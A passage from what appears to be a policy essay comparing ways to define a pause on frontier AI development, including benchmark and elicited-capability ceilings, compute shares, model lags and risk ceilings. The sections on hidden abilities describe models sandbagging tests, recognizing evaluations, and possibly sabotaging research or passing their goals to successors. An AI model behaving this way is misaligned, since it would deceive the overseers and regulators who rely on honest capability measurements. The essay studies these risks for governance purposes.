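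An index lasts longer because its operators can add harder tests, but each addition can change existing scores. Epoch AI warns of this, and its score for Gemini 3 Pro has fallen from 154 to 153. Some revisions are larger. Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused, scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. After the index was revised in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, level with Astra at the top, and the company's announcement of the revised index gave both a score of 53. A ceiling of 60 would have banned Fable 5 but allowed Fable 5.1 after the revision.

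A hold could avoid this by freezing the set of benchmarks, with their difficulties and slopes, on the first day. The frozen set would need to include some tests still hard for the best models at the time. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would get no ECI, and the rule would have to treat it as over the ceiling.

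### Staying under the average

Epoch AI worries that developers train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A ceiling would give developers a reason to train for low scores instead, and a model that recognizes a test could also hold back without being trained to. To catch deliberately low scores, the AI Futures Project suggests having AI systems review the company's research records. Keeping test questions private would make it harder to train a model to fail specific ones, but it would not be enough, because a model can deliberately answer a question wrongly even if it has never seen it before, and METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in.

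Private tests are also hard to compare with public ones. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organization's work, describes an in-house version of the ECI that Anthropic built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the two versions share little data. A government would need a private set of tests that an independent body ran on every company's models.

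A developer can also comply honestly and still improve the one skill that matters. Suppose an index averages ten tests and has a ceiling of 60, and a model scores 60 on each test. If its developer raises the AI research score to 95 and lets the other nine fall to 56, the average drops to 59.9. The ECI is not a simple average, but it also reduces each model to one number, and Epoch AI notes that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. General models with similar ECIs can also differ in a single skill. Three models from late 2025 had ECIs from 151 to 155, so a ceiling of 155 would have allowed them all, but they scored 5%, 20% and 32% on the corrected Tier 4.

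Separate ceilings for each domain would help. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To calculate each index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark fixed and re-estimates the model's capability from that domain's tests alone. It had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none, so a ceiling on the general index could miss a large improvement in hacking.

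Epoch AI scales these indices so that every domain rises at the same overall pace as the general index, and it warns that they cannot show which domain is improving faster over the long run. If every new model became much better at hacking and only slightly better at everything else, a later recalculation could hide part of that trend. A hold would therefore have to keep the original calibration for as long as it lasted. Each domain's score is also less certain than the general index because it is based on fewer tests. Benchmark ceilings also can't cover abilities that no one has thought to test.

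AI research is the domain where a ceiling matters most, but Epoch AI has no separate index for it. Its general index includes some relevant tests, such as METR's time horizons and PostTrainBench, in which AI agents post-train other models. A regulator could build an AI research index from tests like these, but a low ceiling would also reduce the quality of the safety research that the hold is meant to allow. Setting the ceiling at the level of the best model on the hold's first day would avoid that loss, but that model could still help design its successor as well as it could before the hold.

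## Measured elicited capability

A benchmark score comes from one particular setup, and the copies of the system doing research during a hold may work in a better one. A hold could instead limit elicited capability, the best performance that skilled testers can get from a system with a stated budget of effort, tools and compute. To raise the score, testers improve the instructions, build scaffolds, let the model think for longer and, if the rule allows it, train a copy on the kind of task in the test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

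Limiting measured elicited capability comes closest to the purpose of a hold, because the damage a misbehaving copy could do depends on its abilities with the tools and computing time it actually has. Fixed weights and training caps don't account for a better scaffold or a longer thinking budget, but testers would include both the next time they measured the system. Like a benchmark ceiling, this rule would also let developers repair a flawed model.

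METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to elicitation in seven of twelve company policies. Those companies use the results mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under a hold, the results would determine whether anyone may run the model.

### Writing out the limit

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with a description of the elicitation. A hold would therefore have to fix the conditions in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, offer a protocol for registering AI evaluations beforehand, which could serve as a starting point. For a limit on hacking ability, the specification might look like this (the values are invented):

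| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model | The version with the fewest safeguards, identified by its hash |
| Scaffold | Whichever does better, a standard scaffold or the developer's own |
| Tools | Command line and Python, on a closed network |
| Inference budget | 50 million tokens per task, one attempt |
| Feedback | The model learns whether each answer it submits is correct |
| Fine-tuning | Up to 16 worked examples, on a throwaway copy |
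| Tester effort | 240 person-hours |
| Task set | 100 private tasks that take a skilled person from one minute to 40 hours |
| Success rate | 80% |
| Ceiling | A time horizon of 8 hours |

The inference budget used in testing can determine whether a model is legal under a capability ceiling. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results from the institute's suite of short hacking tasks when only this budget was changed. The estimated 80% time horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. Under an 8-hour ceiling, a model at that level would pass at the lower budget and fail at the higher one. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it probably extrapolates beyond the suite, whose longest task in May 2026 took a person 12 hours.

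The success rate matters about as much. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. If its 50% horizon is 8 hours, its odds of success are 1 to 1 on an 8-hour task, 2 to 1 on a 4-hour task, and 4 to 1 on a 2-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% success rate, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

Allowing more attempts also raises the measured level. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. This helps an attacker, who can see which attempt broke into the network, much more than it helps safety research, where someone would have to work out which of five arguments was sound.

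Such a test takes little compute compared with pretraining. For the hypothetical trillion-weight model, 100 tasks at 50 million tokens each would take about 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of its pretraining compute. Longer tasks take more. AISI finds that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. If each of the 100 tasks needed a billion tokens, the test would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

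### How much the usual tests miss

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more models can do with larger inference budgets. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The model could replace its earlier work with a summary when its context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, it saw each answer's score.

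| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

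The gains in mathematics and on the exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The software results look small because evaluators already allow large budgets for those tests. AISI reports that raising a lower budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

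Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct, and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point gain overstates what the model would achieve in practice, because the main analysis gave credit if any submitted answer was right, while a user would have to pick one. Specifications should probably include feedback for hacking but not for open-ended research.

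McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what testers could elicit. They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. AISI saw the same pattern in hacking. For models released over the past year, the estimated growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. Testing with a small budget during a hold would miss part of the improvement in each new model, even if the test stayed the same.

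Testers should also try combinations of models, since a developer could combine several legal ones. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) used results from 21 models on 16 benchmarks to calculate what a perfect selector could achieve. Sending each question to the right model would remove 54% of the errors made by the best single model at the same cost. Also choosing the best of several runs would remove 82%. These figures are upper bounds because no real selector is perfect, but a rule that tested each model alone would miss whatever part of this gain a developer could achieve.

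### An actor with given resources

Larger token budgets often raise the measured result without reaching a maximum. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond it.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), call a model's absolute capability limit "an increasingly elusive target" in *Position*. They argue that capability increasingly depends on things added after training, such as thinking time, scaffolds and special data. These additions cost little compared with pretraining, and once someone has worked out a good scaffold, others can freely reuse it. A developer cannot try every combination before release, and it cannot test at all with classified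 data or equipment that only a government has. The researchers recommend asking instead what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time.

They consider the objection that the base model still sets the limits, since most of the impressive scaffolds were built around models at or near the frontier. They agree that testing models remains necessary, but point out that extra inference can let a small model match larger ones. With a method that combines many attempts, a four-billion-parameter model matched reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Even if the highest level of capability stayed the same, more people could gain access to dangerous capabilities.

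Testers can answer a question about what a particular actor could do, but the terms of the hold must then specify which actor. Testing for 240 person-hours may show what a small criminal group could do with stolen weights. The developer is a much stronger actor because it has the weights and the best engineers, and it could have thousands of AI copies improve the scaffold for months. An outside team cannot match that, so the developer would have to hand over its best scaffolds and its own test results. Goemans and colleagues warn that even a standard matched to the actor may not cover everything that later users find.

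### Abilities that a model does not show

Models may recognize that they are being tested, and some may perform below their real ability. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the tested skill.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this in a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other team had to work out which ones. In 160 person-hours without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it got two right, still slightly worse than guessing.

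Fine-tuning worked much better than detection. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Examples from other tasks did not work, so a hold would have to let testers train on the tasks it measures. Fine-tuning also improved some of the honest models, which is partly why the team kept accusing the wrong ones. These mistakes matter less for a capability ceiling, because testers need to know what a model can do after fine-tuning, not why it did worse before. But Taylor and colleagues used models with artificial faults, all built on one base model, and they warn that performance may be harder to restore in a model whose underperformance was not artificially introduced.

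The other concern is that models may recognize tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined an experimental reinforcement learning run that was part of the training of OpenAI's o3. They measured how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, which checks how a model behaves rather than how much it can do. That rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, although the training included no alignment tasks.

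The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which a hold would use, so the finding does not show that capability scores are already unreliable for this reason, but there is still some cause for concern. The model reasoned more and more about graders and oversight in both kinds of test. In one test, its awareness of being evaluated grew during training only in the version where a high score would block its deployment. A capability ceiling would put every model near the limit in the same position. A model may also notice a test without writing that it has. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), another Apollo researcher, asked how far evaluators could trust the remaining 80% of results.

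### If the testers get better

The hardest problem with this definition is that the measured level can rise when nobody has built a new model. Suppose a hold starts with a ceiling of 14 hours, and testers measure the best model at 12. Six months later, they have learned to elicit more of its capability, and they measure it again alongside a new model, using both the old and new methods.

| | Methods from the first day | Methods six months later |
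|---|---|---|
| First-day model | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| New model | 13 hours | 22 hours |

Nobody has touched the first model's weights, but with the new methods it is 6 hours over the ceiling.

A regulator could conclude that the hold is broken, because anyone who knows the new methods can now get 20-hour work from the model, and an attack does the same harm whether or not the model was capable of it all along. The regulator would then have to keep retesting approved models with the best available methods and restrict any that go over the ceiling. Developers could lose a model because of someone else's discovery, so they would have reason to discourage research on elicitation. So would safety researchers, who might lose the AI copies that do their work.

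A regulator could also conclude that the first measurement was wrong. On this view, the model could do 20-hour work from the beginning, and the ceiling was too low by the same proportion as the measurement. Raising the ceiling from 14 hours to 23 corrects the mistake, and the new model, at 22 hours, complies. The regulator would have to keep the first-day model and retest it whenever the methods change. But the ceiling would then rise with every better scaffold, so the rule would no longer count scaffold gains, and counting them was one of the main reasons for adopting it.

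Current policies contain traces of both readings. According to METR, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which suggests that a later, higher result corrects the earlier one. An older version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required Anthropic to consider a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. For the purpose of retesting, it treated better elicitation much like a bigger model. Under the European Union's code of practice, elicitation should be at least state of the art. A fixed ceiling tied to that standard would become stricter as methods improved.

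It might help to ask which methods existed on the first day. If testers could have used the new scaffold then but did not think of it, they made a mistake. If someone invented it later, or it became practical only because inference got cheaper, capability has risen. This distinction is hard to apply to fine-tuning. The contest between the two teams showed that a worked example can restore an ability that a model was not showing, but can also make an honest model better, so testers cannot tell from a higher score alone which has happened.

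The regulator may not have to choose one reading for every purpose. It can compare the two models with the same methods to decide whether the developer broke the rule. In the table, the new model is about a tenth better, which the original ceiling allowed. The regulator needs the newest methods to decide whether either model is safe to keep running, and both models exceed the limit under those methods. It could leave the developer unpunished and cut the number of tokens each copy may use on a task until the measured horizon falls below 14 hours. AISI's results suggest such a cut can have a large effect. Data centers under inspection could enforce it, but it would not bind anyone who had stolen the weights.

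### A model that already exists

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer would stop training and fine-tuning that model, isolate it, and withhold it from customers. Other developers, once notified, would stop work on similar models. The paper leaves open how dangerous a model would have to be to trigger the pause. Whatever the threshold, testers can only measure a trained model, so the developer already has the weights by the time it pauses. It has to protect them from theft, and, as Barnett notes, no government can later prove that the developer has deleted every copy.

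One reply is to test during training. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate points, and testers can examine each one before the run continues. Under its older policy, Anthropic would do a version of this if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place. It would compare any model still in pretraining with that existing model, and pause if the new one was at least as capable. But a partly trained model does not follow instructions well. Testers would have to give a copy some post-training first, and even then they could not be sure what a full course of reinforcement learning would add. Testing for 240 person-hours would also occupy six people for a week, during which the run would have to wait or continue unchecked.

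A safety margin would cover some of what these early tests miss. Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint each time the compute used doubles, and expects the horizon to grow by no more than half between tests. It also assumes that better methods will later raise the measured level by two thirds, as in the table, and that the true level could be 30% above the measurement. These allowances multiply to 3.25, so the developer would have to stop at a checkpoint that measured 4.3 hours to stay under a 14-hour ceiling.

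AISI's earlier estimate for hacking was one doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate a margin that wide equals about eight months of progress. The copies doing safety research would be correspondingly weaker than the ceiling allows. More frequent tests would reduce the first allowance, and a larger set of tasks would reduce the error.

The allowance for better methods is the hardest to shrink. AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, and to identify the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra inference, which follow fairly regular curves. They consider scaffold gains harder to extrapolate and say developers cannot yet rely heavily on forecasts of either kind. The size of the margin would therefore depend partly on a guess about scaffolds that do not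 exist yet.

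## Limits on research use or on risk instead of capability

Some researchers would limit risk instead of capability. The harm an AI system could do depends on its abilities, on whether it behaves as its developers intend, and on how well they can contain it if it doesn't. Under a capability ceiling, a company that makes its models much safer still may not build a stronger one, and a company with careless security complies as long as its test results don't exceed the ceiling. The AI Futures Project describes the pace of progress as an imperfect proxy for the real concern, existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Other researchers worry mainly about a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI, and they would limit only that use.

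Besides its pause on all training, the group's August 2026 plan contains three rules of this kind.

| Rule | What the rule fixes | What may still rise | What auditors must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | For example, at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Capability, through the remaining 5%, and total compute | What each company's chips are doing, and full records of the safety work |
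| Model lag | The age of any model that does or assists AI research, at least nine months | The capability of new models and, nine months later, of the models doing research | What the models are working on, in enough detail to recognize AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated existential risk, for example 1% a month per company | Capability, as long as safeguards keep up | Almost everything an employee can see, including plans for emergencies |

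The group would start with either the shares or the lag and move to the risk ceiling once competent assessors exist.

### Shares of compute

The 70% minimum for customers probably slows development more than the 25% minimum for safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used illustrative inputs to model three companies racing for a commercial prize. Requiring each company to spend 25% of its compute on safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 53.6%. A limit on capability research shared by all three companies lowered it to 4.1%, but lengthened the most dangerous phase of development from 18 months to 69.

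If a rule limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, the amount can still grow as the company's total compute grows. Suppose the total doubles every six months and the rule cuts the share from 50% to 5%. After about 20 months, the 5% will be as much compute as the 50% was at the start. To hold the amount constant, the regulator would have to keep shrinking the share.

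Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, the AI Futures Project relies on publication to keep companies from using the safety share to make models more capable. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's design only if auditors had approved this in advance, though researchers could request further redactions case by case. Auditors would see the complete records and make sure that companies published any capability gains. A company could also meet the requirement by giving the compute to outside safety groups.

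A company that fears leaks may run its safety experiments on old code, and the results may not apply to its best models. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know the best balance, but it recommends trying a safety share of 5 to 20% soon, partly because the publication rules need working out in practice.

### Models at least nine months old

Under the second rule, companies could sell a new model immediately but could not use it for AI research until nine months after its training ended. If a model finished training in November 2026, the company could start using it to help build its successors in August 2027. The public would usually get new models before the company's own AI researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.

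The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one. If progress became three times as fast, the gap would be more than 30 points. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes for support from people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development, because the rule will be only a small burden if they are right. The lag also delays when a model doing AI research becomes capable enough to sabotage that research or to train the next model to share its goals.

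Auditors would have to decide which work counts as AI research. For example, a model that speeds up a database holding both customer accounts and training data may be assisting AI research even if nobody asked it to. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests combining the lag with a published safety share of compute and banning AI-assisted safety research on the rest of a company's compute. Auditors would then not have to separate safety work from capability work on the rest.

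A variant would replace the age limit with a fixed capability ceiling for models used in AI research. This capability hold would apply only to research use, so stronger models could still be used for other work. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could adopt this variant by itself only if the ceiling were fairly high.

### One percent a month

The third rule would limit risk directly. Several outside organizations would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an irreversible AI takeover during a stated future period. The regulator would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay under the ceiling. A company could lower its estimated risk by slowing down, but also by monitoring models more closely, using safer and less efficient designs, or putting someone in charge of shutting down a model that misbehaves. If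 a company caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, the most useful response would be to stop using that model, which this rule would reward.

The 1% figure comes from an example. The group assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of takeover along the way. It also assumes this rule could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three leading companies, a 40% total works out to roughly 1% a month each. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

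The AI Futures Project concedes that a 1% risk per month is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The group still thinks companies would struggle to stay below 1%, because their models would be changing so quickly.

Regulators would also have to define a takeover. They could wait for an unmistakable sign, such as a billion deaths, but by then governments might have lost the power to intervene. The group prefers earlier signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's data center, though it expects these to be vaguer and harder to agree on.

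### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay proposes a shorter version of the model lag. One of his five principles for American legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

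Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before a new model can be used for capabilities research. The commitment, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so a new model can do safety research immediately. The rule fixes only the delay, so capability may keep rising, and the previous model may keep doing AI research in the meantime. To enforce the rule, auditors would need to know when training ended, which model each research project uses, and whether projects labeled as safety research really are.

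Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, even if six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he calls an optimistic assumption. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

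Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step that Anthropic may lengthen. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarizes other restraints he proposes. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, admit independent evaluators, and submit models for tests that could lead the government to block them. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. This last requirement would limit risk rather than research use, and if the thresholds were strict, it could slow development much more than the 14-day wait. Companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm they caused, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

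Others object that such limits are too broad. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. But it argues that developers have long used AI to improve AI, and that fear of losing control is leading to policies that treat this ordinary practice as a danger. Amodei's wait does restrict that practice, since it applies even when human researchers direct all the work.

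### Thresholds before limits

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would not impose any limit yet. It thinks the evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff toward making existing AI more widely available or making AI research safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for what they can do. Capability might still rise much faster than it does today.

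Most of IFP's 23 recommendations prepare for that decision. IFP wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside the leading companies. The center would draft guidelines on unacceptable risk, on human oversight of automated research, and on how to divide resources between capability and safety work. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. An auditor would need the same information to enforce compute shares or a model lag, but IFP would let companies choose whether to publish it. IFP is wary of creating a regulator that a few companies could capture.

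### How much safety research a ceiling needs

A risk ceiling is feasible only if safety research reduces risk quickly enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, works out how quickly. In its model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability *F* rises from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms the top human experts. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe threatens, is:

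hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*)

The first term is the danger of operating a model at the current level, and the second is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both, and each additional 0.69 of *S* halves the hazard. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn, but the company also spends longer operating each dangerous model.

The question is whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. Gan allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The risk limit is 1.6% a month per company, somewhat looser than the group's example.

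| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of operating the final model without safety knowledge | | 2.82 a month |
| Ceiling for all three companies together | | 0.0492 a month |
| Reduction needed | 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 | about 57-fold |
| Safety knowledge needed | natural logarithm of 57 | 4.05 |
| Most that safety research can add in a month | 0.086 × 2.74 | 0.236 |
| Shortest time needed | 4.05 ÷ 0.236 | 17.2 months |
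| Time available | 18 months at full speed + 12 of delay | 30 months |
| Lowest workable productivity | 17.2 ÷ 30 | 0.57 |

A hazard of 2.82 a month is a rate, so it can exceed 1. If it lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 94%. The 0.086 is the knowledge a company gains each month when it spends 5% of its compute on safety. Each month's gain removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the company devoted all its compute to safety, it would use 20 times as much but learn only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

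The last row shows that no policy can fulfill both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. Even at 0.57, fulfilling both may be impossible, because the calculation includes no compute for building the stronger models.

Gan's workable plan needs a productivity of 0.69. The company uses all its compute for safety in the first year. By the end of that year, its compute has quadrupled, so it can develop new models at the original speed with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and it uses the rest for safety. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so full-speed development would be even more dangerous at 0.69.

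Customers get nothing for 30 months under this plan. Gan estimates that this loses 13% of the value of five years of service, but assumes that compute keeps growing under any rule. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for that growth. In another version, the company spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then gives 39% of its compute to customers. This loses 4.1% of the five-year value and also leaves a risk of about 8%, but it works only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

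These inputs are judgments. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of delay come from the AI Futures Project's example. To estimate the productivity of safety research, Gan took the group's guess that a risk ceiling could cut the risk from 75% to 40% and treated the ceiling as equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Other estimates of the risk are much lower, including 25% from one forecasting group and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Starting from a lower risk would not change the 0.57, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. But if half of what researchers learned stopped applying as models grew more capable, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan estimated.

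The useful result is therefore how risk and delay depend on each other and on how well safety research works. A regulator cannot promise low risk and a short delay without some evidence that the research is effective. The ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If the companies stayed exactly at it for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The 8% result depends on their staying well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would control the chance of catastrophe more directly.

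### If safety research disappoints

Compute shares and model lags fix the development schedule, so the risk is higher if safety research turns out badly. Under a ceiling on risk, development takes longer instead. Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Gan also compared the rules across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, tuning each rule to use a year of delay. Under the main assumptions, the compute-share rule gave 7.7% of compute to capability research, and the model-lag rule set a lag of 21 months.

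| Rule | If safety research achieves nothing | Change in catastrophe risk across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute shares | Risk rises by 5.4 points | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Model lag | Risk rises by 16.8 points | From a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |
| Risk ceiling | The final model can never meet the ceiling | From a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |

When research achieves nothing, the lag does worse because it slows development most near the end, so companies spend longer operating their most dangerous models. The shares do well across the ten versions because they move compute into safety research early.

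This bears on the AI Futures Project's own objection that fixed shares gain time mostly at low capability. The group replies that a lag gains time later, and that a risk ceiling can slow companies down when it matters most. It adds that early time has some value if security is weak, because rivals would have only weaker models to steal.

Gan's results more strongly support pausing early. In the model, a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 15% if it comes at the start, and no later start does better. What researchers learn early protects every later model. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose their value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30%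 to 27%.

### Who judges the risk?

Whether a company meets the risk ceiling also depends on who the assessors are. They cannot check their estimates against past AI takeovers, and experts disagree widely. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.8% and 3.1%, the average is 1.4% and the company exceeds a 1% ceiling. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.55% and the company complies. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to influence who gets appointed. The AI Futures Project expects them to press assessors to call their AI safe, and warns that a badly run scheme could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. METR has already assessed risks at AI companies, but its report contained no numerical estimates, so assessors would have to develop a method for producing them.

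Governments could also abuse the system by finding that a company they disliked was too dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised a similar objection to Amodei's proposals, according to Freedom Bunker. He called the regulator a single point of failure because nothing in the proposals ensures that the officials in charge are trustworthy. Compute shares are safer in this respect because they apply equally to every leading company, and it is easier to prove that a record of a company's chip use is false than that a judgment is biased.

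The AI Futures Project accepts these objections and answers them mainly by having regulators start with limits on things auditors can count, while the assessors gain experience. The group still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best long-term rule, because the other two slow a careful company as much as a careless one. But a monthly ceiling may give companies little reason to fund alignment research that takes years to produce results, and Gan's plan relies on those results. To support that research, a regulator could keep the published safety share and let assessors tighten the limit on capability research but never relax it. Pressure on the assessors could then do less damage, though companies would lose the reward for proving that a stronger model was safe.

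## How much AI research labor each definition allows

A hold is worth its cost only if AI copies get a lot of safety research done before it ends. How much they do depends on how many copies there are as well as on how good each one is, and most definitions of a hold restrict only how good they are. Two lines of arithmetic separate the parts:

copies = research compute ÷ compute per copy

research labor = copies × speed × quality

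Research compute is the computing power that a company uses to run copies of a model for research. The hypothetical trillion-weight model needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At that rate, 10¹⁸ FLOP a second would run 10,000 copies. Speed is how fast each copy works, and quality is how much useful progress it makes with a given amount of work.

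With a fixed amount of compute, a company has to trade off how many copies it runs, how fast they write, and how long they think. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second needs twice the compute, so the company can run only half as many. A copy that uses four times as many tokens on each problem gets through a quarter as many problems, so longer thinking makes sense mainly for problems the copy would otherwise fail to solve.

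A fixed-weights rule fixes the model's size, most of its quality, and most of the compute each copy needs. Better scaffolds can still raise quality, and better inference software can still reduce the compute per copy. Caps on pretraining and post-training slow the rise in quality, but they let developers train smaller models that do the same work with less compute. Ceilings on benchmark scores or elicited capability limit quality directly. None of these rules limits research compute, so the number of copies can grow as fast as the company can get chips. Minimum compute shares set a lower limit on research compute and let quality rise.

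### Eleven times the safety compute

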